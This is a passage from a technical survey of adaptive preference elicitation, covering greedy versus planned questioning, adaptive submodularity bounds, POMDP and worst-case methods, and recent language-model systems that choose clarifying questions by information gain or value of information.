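The best-known condition under which greedy choice works well is *adaptive submodularity*, which Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, introduced as a version of diminishing returns for decisions made in sequence. Write Δ(q | a) for the expected gain from question q when the system already has the answers a. The gain can be in any measure of progress, such as the share of wrong hypotheses eliminated. The measure is adaptive submodular if

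Δ(q | a) ≥ Δ(q | a′)

whenever a′ contains all the answers in a and possibly more. In words, learning more never makes a remaining question more valuable. Boutilier's example violates this, since the gain from asking about outcome 5 rises from 0 to 0.20.

If adaptive submodularity holds and no question has a negative expected gain, a greedy system that asks k questions achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best plan of k questions achieves. With twice as many questions, it achieves at least 86% of what the best plan achieves with k. When some questions take more time or effort than others, the system should choose the one with the highest gain per unit of time or effort. Golovin and Krause also show that without adaptive submodularity, the problem can be so hard that no efficient algorithm comes close to the best plan. They compare the worst cases to a treasure hunt in which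 the treasure's location can be found only by combining the answers to a whole group of questions.

The guarantee assumes that the system's prior is correct, but it weakens only gradually if errors in the prior distort the estimated gains by a limited factor. It also assumes that questions reveal the user's preferences without changing them.

The game of Twenty Questions meets these conditions if the answers are always correct. Each answer eliminates some possibilities, and a question can't eliminate more of them later than it would have earlier. The greedy method asks the question that divides the remaining probability most evenly. If the player may ask any yes/no question, the best strategy needs between H and H + 1 questions on average, where H is the entropy of the possibilities in bits, a classical result given in *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018). Six equally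 likely pairs have an entropy of 2.58 bits, and the plan of 2.67 questions is the best possible.

Most systems have a limited list of questions, which may not include one that splits the possibilities evenly. Greedy choice then has a weaker guarantee. Golovin and Krause's original bound on the cost of reaching a goal had a flawed proof. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) then disproved the corrected bound with an example that has only four tests. The corrected bound implied that greedy choice would be optimal in this example, but its cost is 15% higher than that of the best plan.

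The bound that still holds comes from Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*. They proved that greedy choice asks, on average, at most 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) times as many questions as the best plan, where Q is the goal and η is the smallest amount by which the system can fall short of it. To identify one of six pairs, the system must eliminate five, and the smallest shortfall is one, so Q/η is 5. The bound would allow about ten times the optimal number of questions, although halving achieves the optimum. The bound limits the worst case and gives little information about typical performance.

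### Does information gain avoid the trap?

The usual reply to Boutilier's example is that a system should choose questions by expected information gain instead. Such a system would at least ask a question, because the one about outcome 6 provides 0.92 bits of information if the user answers correctly, even though its EVOI is zero. If the system could ask only which of the first six outcomes the user loves, maximising information gain would lead to the optimal plan.

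But the system can also ask whether outcome 7 is worth more than 0.75. The two answers are equally likely, so this question provides a full bit, and the system would choose it over the question about outcome 6. Depending on the answer, it could then ask about 0.775 or 0.725 and gain another full bit. No yes/no question can provide more than that, so the criterion would let the system keep asking about outcome 7 forever. Yet the exact value of outcome 7 is irrelevant once the system has identified the loved pair, because outcome 7 is worth at most 0.8 and the right gamble is worth at least 0.9.

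Counting only information about which decision is best doesn't always fix this problem. It works in Boutilier's example, where questions about outcome 7 then score zero, but *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives a family of counterexamples. Suppose there are 1,024 decisions, numbered in binary and equally likely to be best. Ten of the available questions each ask for one digit of the best decision's number, but a hidden switch may have reversed all ten answers. Another question reveals the position of the switch, so eleven questions are enough to find the best decision.

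But on its own, none of these eleven questions changes the probability of any decision, so they all start with a score of zero under both EVOI and information gain about the decision. The best a greedy system can do is ask about the decisions one by one ("is it number 1?"), which takes more than 500 questions on average. Some questions in preference assessment resemble the switch. For example, knowing how generously someone uses a five-star scale makes all their hotel ratings more informative, even though it doesn't reveal which hotel they would like.

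Golovin and colleagues proposed a different score, called EC². It counts the pairs of hypotheses that call for different decisions, weighted by their probabilities, and the system asks the question expected to eliminate the most weight. Boutilier's six hypotheses form 15 pairs. A yes about outcome 6 eliminates 14 of them and a no eliminates 9, whereas questions about outcome 7 eliminate none. EC² is adaptive submodular, so greedy choice has a guarantee again. However, the score ignores how much is at stake. It gives the same weight to two flights that differ by a dollar as to two that differ by a thousand, so the system would still need a separate rule for when to stop.

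Golovin and colleagues also compared the methods on a task close to preference assessment. Simulated people chose between pairs of lotteries, sometimes inconsistently, and the goal was to identify which of four economic theories described them. Myopic value of information did significantly worse than asking questions at random. Information gain did better than random questions, and a fast approximation of EC² did better still. When the researchers also made the theories' parameters uncertain, the approximation lost its advantage over information gain.

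When the aim is to learn the utility function, greedily choosing the question with the largest information gain can be the best policy over several questions. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) proved this for questions that ask people to choose between options, under certain assumptions about errors. The system can always find a question as informative as the last, so it loses nothing by taking the largest gain now. The greedy policy can fail when the set of questions is restricted. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) points out that it is sometimes better to accept a modest gain early to reach larger ones later.

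### Which real tasks have this problem?

A myopic system gets stuck when no single answer can change its decision. The most common cause is probably a strong default, such as a patient's existing treatment or a customer's current insurance policy. Several small reasons to switch may together justify switching, even though none would alone.

Complementary attributes make the problem worse. A family might give up its usual resort for one with both good skiing and childcare, but not for one with only skiing or only childcare. If the system's prior makes the combination unlikely, a question about skiing alone won't change the booking. Boutilier's 2002 paper includes an auction with the same structure, in which a bidder may want two goods together but have no use for either alone.

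Greedy choice tends to do well in many everyday decisions. When several flights are close in expected utility, one good answer can change which is best, as with the $44 question in the flight example. Greedy choice also tends to do well when each attribute matters independently and no option has a large lead.

Tests outside preference assessment suggest that the loss from greedy choice is often modest but varies. Krause and Guestrin found that optimal plans for scheduling temperature readings reduced uncertainty by only several percent more than greedy choice did. In a task that involved asking an expert questions to locate the boundaries of certain DNA regions, the optimal plan's error rate after six answers was 25% lower than that of greedy choice. In *Leveraged Learning* (2026), greedy choice matched the best plan at every length in the main example, but according to the paper it can fail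 under other priors.

If every question has an EVOI below its cost, a system can check for the trap before accepting a default by calculating the value of knowing the user's utility function exactly. That value was $80 in the flight example. In Boutilier's example it is 0.20, ten times the cost of a question, so a longer plan is worth looking for.

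## How can a sequence of questions be planned?

An interview plan must specify what to ask first, what to ask after each possible answer, and when to stop and decide. Even short interviews allow too many plans to compare one by one. A system with 100 yes/no questions has 100 choices for the first question and 99 for the follow-up to each of its two answers, which gives 100 × 99 × 99 = 980,100 two-question plans. Planning methods differ mainly in how they avoid comparing every plan.

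### Elicitation as a POMDP

Boutilier treated the whole interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a standard model of acting in sequence when the true state of the world is hidden. In preference elicitation it has these parts:

- The hidden state is the user's utility function u, which stays the same throughout the interview. (Preferences that change need a different model.)
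- The actions are queries and final decisions. A decision ends the interview.
- The observations are the user's answers. A user with utility function u gives answer r to query q with probability Pr(r | q, u), which allows for mistakes.
- Each query q has a cost c(q), and a final decision d pays its expected utility EU(d, u).

The system never sees u, so it has to act on its belief P. After each answer it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

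P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) · P(u) / Pr(r | q, P)

The denominator is the overall probability of the answer under the old belief. Write P_r for the updated belief, and V(P) for the most the system can expect from belief P onwards, after paying for any further questions. V satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r) ] }

The first term is the value of deciding now, and the second is the value of asking the best question and continuing optimally. The factor γ is slightly below 1, such as 0.95, so that a later decision is worth less than the same decision now. (Boutilier's paper adds the cost instead of subtracting it, so the cost must be negative there.) The system needs no separate stopping rule, because it stops as soon as the first term is at least as large as the second. Replacing V(P_r) with the expected utility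 of the best immediate decision and setting γ to 1 returns us to the myopic rule of comparing EVOI with cost.

The two weak flight questions from the last section show how this works. Each answer is equally likely to move the probability of u₁ from 0.6 to 0.5 or to 0.7. Suppose each question costs $2 and delay costs nothing. We start at the end, with the choice the software faces after the first answer:

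| Probability of u₁ after the first answer | Book now | Ask the second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $390.00 | $400.71 |
| 0.5 | $450.00 | $448.00 |

The software should ask again in the first case and book flight C in the second. Asking the first question is therefore worth −2 + 0.5 × 400.71 + 0.5 × 450 = $423.35, which is $3.35 more than the $420 from booking C immediately. Committing to both questions in advance would gain only $2.35, because half the time the software would ask a second question whose answer couldn't change the booking.

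### Why standard solvers fail

With two candidate utility functions, the expected value of any complete plan is a straight line when plotted against the probability of u₁, and V is the height of the highest line at each probability. Standard POMDP solvers for finite problems use this structure to store V as a list of lines, or of flat surfaces when there are more candidates.

Real utilities are continuous. With n outcomes, the utility function can be any point in an n-dimensional cube, and the belief is a probability density over that cube. Queries are continuous too, because a standard gamble can use any probability between 0 and 1. Boutilier notes that V then has no convenient closed form, so a solver has to approximate it.

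Even storing the belief is difficult. Suppose the system starts with a bell curve over the utility of business class, and the user says this utility is above 0.5. Since the user may be mistaken, the new belief consists of the parts of the curve above and below 0.5, with different weights. This is no longer a bell curve, and each further answer cuts it into more pieces.

### Computing a policy in advance

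Boutilier's experiments represented beliefs as mixtures of uniform distributions, which we can picture as weighted boxes. Each box sets a lower and an upper bound on every outcome's utility, and all values in between are equally likely. Asking whether one outcome's utility is at least some cut-off splits the box there into two smaller boxes. Suppose the utility of business class could be anything from 0 to 1, and the user says it is at least 0.7. With a 3% error rate, the box from 0.7 to 1 gets a weight of 0.93, and the box from 0 to 0.7 gets 0.07. The number of boxes can double with each answer, reaching 1,024 after ten, so the system discards those with very little weight.

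The method then needs an estimate of each question's value. For each outcome, Boutilier fitted a quadratic function of a single box's bounds and the question's cut-off. Linear functions did poorly because the value of a question rises and then falls as the cut-off moves across the box.

Training takes place before any user arrives and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a box and a question at random.
2. Work out the belief that would follow each answer.
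3. Find the best next action for each of those beliefs under the current estimates, by checking every decision and searching for the best cut-off for every outcome.
4. Combine the results as in the Bellman equation, and adjust the quadratic function towards the total.

In the first round of training, the system looks only one question ahead. It needs no estimates, because it can calculate the value of a final decision exactly. Later rounds build on these values to account for longer sequences. During an interview, the system only has to look up the value of each available action, take the best one and update its boxes.

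One step in this method is unsound. The quadratic functions apply to single boxes, but a real belief is a mixture of many. Boutilier values a question under a mixture by averaging its values under the separate boxes. The paper's proof that this is exact assumes that a mixed belief is worth the average of its parts' values, but that average is only an upper limit. In the flight example, the software could expect $500 if it were going to learn the utility function before booking, but only $420 otherwise. Averaging treats every question as if it will reveal which part of the mixture is true, so even the question about ice cream would seem to be worth the $80 difference.

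On a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, the average *Bellman error* was about 2.5%. This is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when both use the system's own estimates. It measures whether the estimates agree with one another, not whether the recommendations are good, and it probably wouldn't reveal the averaging problem. The main phase of training took about 3.3 hours on a 933 MHz computer, after which choosing an action took a few hundredths of a second. At the time per update reported for 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, training would take about 38 hours. Boutilier expected factored utility functions to make larger problems more manageable.

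The system usually asked few questions, but Boutilier reports that it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In the seven-outcome example, it sometimes asked repeatedly about one outcome when it already had enough information to make the best decision. Boutilier attributed this to the loose approximation. The averaging step probably also contributes, since it inflates the value of asking.

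The paper leaves a systematic comparison with greedy questioning to a longer version. Its only direct comparison uses the seven-outcome example, which Boutilier designed to make greedy choice fail. The POMDP remains the right description of the problem, but these experiments don't show that solving it approximately gives users better recommendations than greedy questioning does.

### Planning for the worst case

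A system without a reliable prior can plan against the worst case instead. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, developed methods for high-stakes choices, such as how a public agency in Los Angeles should allocate scarce housing to people who are homeless. Their system asks the user to compare pairs of policies. In one version it fixes all the questions in advance, as a paper questionnaire must. It looks for the set of questions that guarantees the best result even if the answers turn out to be as unhelpful as possible:

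max over questions → min over answers → max over recommendations → min over utility functions still possible

Ten comparisons with two possible answers each can produce 1,024 patterns of answers, and the plan needs a recommendation for every pattern. Vayanos and colleagues start with a few patterns and find the best questions for those. They then search for a pattern under which these questions guarantee less than expected, add it to the problem and solve again. This method, combined with a technique for ignoring reorderings of the same questions, made the computation 135 times faster on average.

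Five planned questions achieved a guaranteed utility of 0.72, on a scale where 0 means asking nothing and 1 means knowing the user's utility function. Five random questions achieved 0.44. Ten planned questions achieved 0.78, compared with 0.56 for ten random ones, but took more than two hours to compute.

The researchers also wrote down the full problem for an interview that adapts to each answer. This was much harder to solve, so they chose each question as if it were the last. After ten questions, this myopic version guaranteed at least 0.91 for each of 50 simulated users. The comparison with the fixed questionnaire's 0.78 isn't exact, because that questionnaire had to cover every possible pattern of answers, not just those of 50 users. Still, it suggests that adapting matters more than planning ahead.

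Two polyhedral methods scored only 0.25 and 0.28 after ten questions, while random questions scored 0.54. All these methods chose one question at a time, so the lead of the researchers' method in the adaptive test came from judging questions by their effect on the recommendation, not from planning.

Their model also weakens the objection that a single mistaken answer can ruin a worst-case method. If the user prefers x to y, the system concludes only that u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε, where ε allows for error, and it limits the total error across all answers. A user who slightly misjudges two similar policies therefore no longer rules out their own utility function. A large mistake can still rule it out, and someone has to set the limit on total error.

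Worst-case planning can also make questions look useless. Vayanos and colleagues prove that if the system maximises guaranteed utility and can recommend any blend of its options, asking questions never improves the guarantee, because the best blend already hedges against every possible user. Minimax regret doesn't have this problem.

### When the decision is itself a sequence

Sometimes the system must recommend a series of actions that depend on how events turn out. A traveller might book a cheap flight with a tight connection and, if the first leg is late, choose between waiting for the next flight and taking a train. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) represents such problems as decision trees with known probabilities and an unknown utility function. The system must find a good *policy*, meaning a choice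 for every decision point the user might reach.

The method works backwards from the last decisions. At each decision point, it first removes any option that could not be best under any utility function consistent with the user's answers so far. If the remaining options leave too much regret, it asks the user questions until the regret is small enough. It then keeps one option and moves to the previous decision. Each question is a standard gamble about a single outcome, because comparing two whole policies would be too difficult.

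One worked example had eight policies, with outcomes ranging from 0 to 20. The system first eliminated the policies that could never be best, which left three. It then asked whether the user would rather have 5 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 20. The user chose the gamble, which gave the system enough information to pick a policy.

The method also worked on trees with 18 levels, which have 2⁵¹¹ policies. It needed about 23 questions and 65 seconds to find a policy whose regret was at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Benabbou and Perny compared this with finding every policy that might be optimal before asking anything. On trees with 12 levels, that approach took 726 seconds instead of 1.2, but it needed only 9.4 questions on average instead of 19.7. Mixing questions with the search therefore saved computing time but took more of the user's time, so searching first is better if the computation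 can run overnight.

The method plans the user's actions but doesn't plan its questions, which it chooses one at a time by halving the widest range of uncertainty. It also asks all its questions before the user acts. In the travel example, the software could ask about trains only if the first leg was late, so it would usually not need to ask. A POMDP that included both the journey and the questions could delay questions in this way, but it would be even harder to solve.

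### Planning during the conversation

Boutilier computed in advance what to do under every belief. In 2003, Hillary Holloway and Chelsea White also formulated elicitation as a POMDP and modelled uncertainty about preferences with probabilities. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these early methods, which worked out complete policies beforehand, with planning during the conversation. A system that plans during the conversation only has to consider situations that can follow from the answers it has already received.

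The simplest way to plan a sequence of questions is to look a fixed number of questions ahead, ask the first question of the best plan, and plan again after the answer. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) reviews this approach for the related problem of choosing which measurements to pay for before making a prediction. Looking one step ahead often performs well on that problem.

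The computation required grows quickly as a system looks further ahead. With 100 yes/no questions, a system must evaluate 200 question-and-answer combinations to look one step ahead, 39,600 to look two steps ahead and about 7.8 million to look three steps ahead. With 18 questions, the figures are 36, 1,224 and 39,168.

Martin and colleagues reduced the computation needed for each evaluation by replacing Bayesian updating with two learned predictors. One predicts the user's answer to a possible question from the conversation so far. The other predicts from the conversation how much the user would like the item the system would recommend at that point. A company could train both on records of past conversations and users' later satisfaction, without assuming a particular form of utility function. The best of the five neural network designs the researchers tried ignores the order of the answers.

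They used these predictors in two kinds of search. Exhaustive search evaluates every sequence up to a fixed length. *Monte Carlo tree search* concentrates on promising sequences. It repeatedly follows a path of questions and simulated answers, favouring questions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. At the end of the path it adds one new step, estimates the value of the resulting recommendation, and updates the scores of the questions along the path with that estimate. After a set number of repetitions, it chooses the next question to ask.

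The tests used film ratings from two MovieLens datasets and reviews of CDs and vinyl records from Amazon. The questions were of the form "Do you like science fiction movies?" The smaller MovieLens dataset provided 18 genres to ask about, and the researchers limited the other two datasets to their 100 most common attributes. Each conversation lasted up to ten rounds, with a 10% chance that the user would quit in each round. All the users were simulated. The researchers derived a list of numbers for each user from the ratings and used it both to generate answers and to score recommendations.

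The learned predictors were faster than an explicit Bayesian model and gave recommendations that were at least as good. Exhaustive search gave higher utility than tree search, but it was feasible beyond one step only on the smaller MovieLens dataset. The researchers still expected tree search to do better when computing time is limited and there are many possible questions, because it doesn't have to evaluate them all.

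We can learn little from this about how much planning helps. On the two larger datasets, the only exhaustive search the researchers could run was the ordinary myopic method. If that greedy method beat tree search there too, it did better than planning, but the fault could lie with the search rather than with planning itself. The program picked each question at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had tried it, so with 100 questions and a small budget it may often have picked a mediocre one.

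The simulated users also favoured greedy choice of questions. Their utilities were sums of separate contributions, so no two attributes were valuable only in combination. They had a 0.1 chance of quitting in each round, so they answered 5.9 questions on average and only 35% answered all ten. This puts any plan whose benefits come late at a disadvantage. Such quitting is realistic, but the experiment therefore gave planning little chance to help.

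### What later comparisons found

Later studies differ on how much planning helps, partly because they measure different things. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result on preferences. Its system asks a user to compare pairs of options. It chooses the pairs by Monte Carlo tree search, with the goal of reducing the total variance of its belief about the user's utility function over the whole interview. An approximate belief update that takes less than a second makes this practical.

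Wang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users with six to ten options and two to five criteria. It left less uncertainty than six other rules on all three measures, although some of those rules were also designed to be less short-sighted. In most settings, its lead grew as the number of questions rose from two to eight, as we would expect if planning were responsible. However, the rules differed in how they scored questions as well as how far they looked ahead, so planning may not account for the whole lead. The tests also did not measure how much users lost by following the recommendation.

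Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, made a more direct comparison. Their system chooses survey questions and the people to ask, then predicts how the whole group would answer other questions. The greedy version chose the question with the highest expected information gain, as estimated by a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The planning version took the ten best questions by that measure and simulated the rest of the survey three times for each. After four rounds, the proportions of answers they predicted correctly were as follows:

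| Share of people asked each round | Everyone: greedy | Everyone: planning | Hardest 10%: greedy | Hardest 10%: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.488 | 0.485 | 0.356 | 0.372 |
| 30% | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.441 | 0.464 |
| 50% | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.547 |

The "hardest 10%" are the people for whom seeing real answers would improve the predictions most. Planning made almost no difference overall but gave small gains for this group when the system could ask fewer people. For the hardest 5%, planning did worse than greedy choice when the system could ask half the group. Ding and colleagues concluded that the gains didn't justify the extra computation. They also proved that greedy choice is close to optimal for this task if questions have diminishing returns.

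But their planner considered only questions that the greedy rule already ranked highly. It could easily miss a question that has little immediate value but makes later answers more informative, which is the kind planning is meant to find. It also ran only three simulations per question, so its estimates were noisy. The result is good evidence against adding this sort of planner to this sort of survey, but weaker evidence against planning in general.

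*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) argues that planning would add little when a system asks five questions about a user who may care about any of 15 criteria. If the system has a model of which preferences tend to occur together, a greedy rule will already favour questions whose answers help it infer many others. The paper's five ways of choosing questions differed by at most 0.04 in performance, but none of them planned ahead, so the paper did not measure how much planning would add. According to the paper, planning is likely to matter more when the system can ask fewer questions, when a few criteria matter much more than the rest, or when its model of users is weaker.

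The clearest measurements of the value of looking ahead come from outside preference assessment. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) compares exact searches of different depths on problems where an agent asks questions before making a prediction. In one set of problems, the answer to the first useful question shows which later questions matter but gives no information about the right prediction. Similarly, a travel assistant might ask whether a trip is for work or leisure to choose between asking about arrival times and prices next, even if the answer doesn't favour any flight.

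The agent scored 1 for a correct prediction, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, minus a penalty for the questions it asked. Across 16 noisy versions of this task, it scored 0.037 more when it looked three questions ahead than when it looked two ahead. In a more extreme task, where no answer was useful until the agent had the complete set, it scored 0.442 more when it looked all the way ahead than when it stopped one step short. The value of planning further ahead depended heavily on how much the usefulness of each answer depended on the others.

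Sengupta also found a substitute for deep search. It scores each question by how much the answer would reveal about the hidden cause behind all the answers, instead of about the final prediction. In the travel example, the hidden cause might be the type of trip, so a question about work or leisure would score well from the start. The method then looks one question ahead and estimates what would happen if the agent kept choosing questions by this score and stopped when further questions were no longer worthwhile. On the 16 noisy versions, the method came within about 0.003 of the three-step search with about a twelfth of the computation.

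The shortcut depends on a good description of the hidden cause. When Sengupta rewrote that description to include the random errors in three of the questions, the shortcut's score fell to zero in all 160 trials, but exact search was unaffected. Using a complete utility function as the hidden cause may create a similar problem, because it contains many details that don't affect the decision. Using a few types of traveller instead could work better, if real travellers fit those types.

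Deep search can also give worse results if it runs out of time. With a tight limit on computation, Sengupta's original three-step search scored 0.028 less than a two-step search, because it fell back on a one-step choice whenever it couldn't finish evaluating any three-step plan. Completing the two-step search first, and keeping its choice unless a finished three-step plan was better, removed the loss. An assistant that has to reply within a second or two could likewise start with the greedy question and replace it only if it finds a better plan in time.

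## Can language models work out which question is worth asking?

The methods described so far need someone to list the attributes in advance, write down the possible utility functions and specify how each kind of user would answer each question. This is feasible for flights, but nobody has prepared a catalogue for a request like "plan a weekend my parents will enjoy". A language model can supply the missing parts in ordinary words while the conversation runs. Most methods of this kind repeat five steps:

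1. The model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. It predicts how a user who fitted each hypothesis would answer each question.
4. An ordinary program turns these predictions into a score for each question, usually its expected information gain.
5. The system asks the question with the highest score, updates its belief after the answer and starts again.

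This doesn't require retraining the model, because the question is chosen by a calculation and the model only provides the inputs.

Suppose a traveller asks for "a flight to Lisbon on Friday". The model writes three hypotheses, which we treat as equally likely, and two questions. It predicts the following chances of a yes:

| Hypothesis | "Is this trip for work?" | "Do you prefer morning flights?" |
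|---|---|---|
| Employee whose company pays | 90% | 50% |
| Student who wants the lowest fare | 10% | 40% |
| Retired couple who want no connections | 10% | 60% |
| **Any traveller** | 37% | 50% |

The answer about mornings is harder to predict, with an entropy of 1.00 bits against 0.95 for the question about work. But knowing which hypothesis is true would still leave an average of 0.98 bits of uncertainty about mornings, compared with 0.47 bits for work. The expected information gain is therefore 0.02 bits for mornings and 0.48 bits for work, so the software asks about work. If the answer is yes, the probability of the employee rises from 33% to 82%. If it is no, that probability falls to 5%, the student and the couple are left at 47% each, and the model can write new questions to tell those two apart.

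### Getting usable beliefs out of a model

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis published an early method of this kind in 2023. According to *BED-LLM*, their method and several later ones assumed that each hypothesis fully determines the user's answer. Under that assumption, the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. In our example, that would be the useless question about mornings.

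*BED-LLM* dropped this assumption and also changed how the system forms its beliefs. When simply given the conversation and asked for hypotheses, the models favoured a few possibilities too strongly. GPT-4o often produced guesses that contradicted earlier answers, more so as the conversation grew. The method therefore requests hypotheses in varied batches, checks each against every previous answer, discards those that don't fit and gives the rest equal weight.

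The main test was Twenty Questions, with a second language model answering. The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models, each of which had to identify 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. These are the average success rates over all the models and categories, calculated from the paper's results:

| How the system chose questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the next question directly | 30% |
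| The model reasoned in writing first | 40% |
| The model picked from the full method's list of candidates | 39% |
| Expected information gain with unchecked hypotheses | 27% |
| Entropy of the answer only, with checked hypotheses | 58% |
| Full method | 71% |

With unchecked hypotheses, the calculation did slightly worse than letting the model choose questions without it. Even a correct formula doesn't help if the hypotheses it uses contradict what the user has already said.

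The second test was closer to preference assessment. The system asked five multiple-choice questions about a simulated user's taste in movies and then recommended ten films. The full method again produced better recommendations than direct prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions, and scoring by entropy alone gave no improvement. A taste in films is vaguer than a secret animal, so it is harder to tell which answers it rules out.

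### Why not let the model choose?

A simpler system, shown in the 39% row of the table, gives the model some candidate questions and lets it pick the best. The model had the same hypotheses and candidates as the full method, so nearly all of the 32-point gap comes from replacing the calculation with the model's judgement.

Such judgements also vary widely between models. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave 11 open-weight models 142 short arguments on controversial topics. They asked each model whether each argument was worth pursuing for each of 71 objectives, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. Most correlations between pairs of models' scores were between 0.2 and 0.6. All the models gave high scores to an argument about multi-party systems when the objective concerned the same topic. When the objective concerned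 collectivism, two Llama models and a Gemma model scored that argument at 0.97 or above, while three Qwen models scored it at almost zero.

These differences add up over an interview. In a simulation, each model repeatedly chose one of seven possible views to ask a respondent about. After 100 choices, Phi-4-mini had covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B had covered 45. The choice of model determined how broad the interview was, but the simulation can't show which interview was better because the respondent's answers were decided by coin toss.

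The models also did not reliably give repetition a low score. Qwen2.5-14B scored near-repeats of confirmed views at 0.90 without the earlier conversation in its prompt and at 0.89 with it. When De Lima and Yang added an instruction that repeated information is less valuable, the scores were 0.82 without the conversation and 0.26 with it. The same instruction had no such effect on Qwen2.5-7B or Ministral 8B. Larger and newer models may need less prompting, but a designer who relies on a model to judge which questions are worth asking should at least test how it scores repeats.

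### Planning over a tree of conversations

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from one question to two. The system writes three candidate questions, then three follow-up questions for each possible answer. With yes/no answers, this gives 6 × 6 = 36 branches. The system calculates how much uncertainty would remain at the end of each branch, then works backwards to the first question, as in Boutilier's POMDP but measuring bits of information instead of utility. It can reuse many of its predictions because a predicted answer depends only on the question and the hypothesis, not on what came before.

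The researchers tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2 on a version of Twenty Questions with 111 possible items and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. They compared it with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier tree-search method in which every answer eliminates the hypotheses that don't match. They also modified that method so that a mismatch lowers a hypothesis's probability instead of eliminating it.

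| Method | Twenty Questions | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Tree search, answers eliminate hypotheses | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| Tree search, softened | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 46.0% |

All three tree searches looked two questions ahead, so we can't tell from these figures what the second step of planning adds. On Twenty Questions, softening the elimination rule was enough to match CA-BED. Under the original rule, as with strict bounds on utility, one unexpected answer can permanently rule out the truth. For example, an employee adding a holiday to a conference might say the trip isn't for work.

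The murder mysteries suit CA-BED better because their clues rarely point to a single suspect, and CA-BED predicts a graded probability for each answer where the older method predicts only yes or no. But the improvement may not come from better questions. When the researchers gave the finished conversations to a stronger reasoning model, it named the murderer from 94.9% of the directly prompted conversations but only 43.0% of CA-BED's. Arnould and colleagues suggest that direct prompting often tests a guess outright, which makes the answer obvious to a later reader. If so, the directly prompted model often had the evidence it needed but failed to use it, and part of CA-BED's advantage comes from drawing conclusions from the answers.

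Multiple-choice questions raised the success rate on Twenty Questions to 89.2% and shortened the average conversation from 12.8 turns to 8.8. On the mysteries, the success rate fell to 38.0% because the model often wrote overlapping options, so its predictions no longer matched what a given answer meant.

### Scoring what the answer is for

These systems only have to identify something, whereas an assistant usually has to act for the user. Information gain doesn't account for which details affect that action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of EVOI instead. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a few weighted hypotheses about the user's intent. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights, drafts the response it would then give, and scores that draft against each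 hypothesis. It then subtracts a penalty for the words the user would have to read and write. It asks a question only if the resulting score is higher than the score for responding at once.

REVOIR also accounts for whether the user can correct a mistake. If an assistant proposes an itinerary, the traveller can reply that the departure is too early, so the proposal itself works as a question. That reply comes too late once the assistant has bought a non-refundable ticket. Methods that keep asking until uncertainty is low treat both situations alike.

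The first test used ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who had one particular meaning in mind. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections allowed, two other methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. One was a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain, and the other asked questions until uncertainty was low enough. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B that allowed corrections, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not have the same effect as REVOIR's calculation. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and its accuracy did not improve consistently.

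In the second test, the assistant had to plan a cooking task, such as making an omelette, for a simulated user with hidden preferences like "use non-dairy milk". All methods used Llama-3.1-70B. Without any examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, roughly the same as a system that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, it satisfied 59% for users who were among those examples and 56% for new ones. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

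The examples raised REVOIR's score by about seven points without any change in how it chose questions. They helped it predict what users might want, which improved both its questions and its final plan.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so like other myopic methods it can wrongly ask nothing, as in Boutilier's seven-outcome example. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for efficient ways to estimate further ahead.

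### Learning about users from data

A system can learn from records of what other people wanted instead of relying on a language model's guesses. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* does this with a method called CAPE (Pep in an earlier version of the paper). Before it questions a user, CAPE learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to occur together. One answer from the user then changes its predictions about many preferences it never asks about.

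In one example, two users ask for an explanation of why someone might walk to work. The system first asks both how much they would like a conversational tone. The user who says "very much" is then asked about humour, and the user who says "not at all" is asked about formal definitions. After five questions, the system has found all three preferences that each user cares about. A language model trained by reinforcement learning, which the next section covers, asks both users the same five questions and finds one preference for the first user and none for the second.

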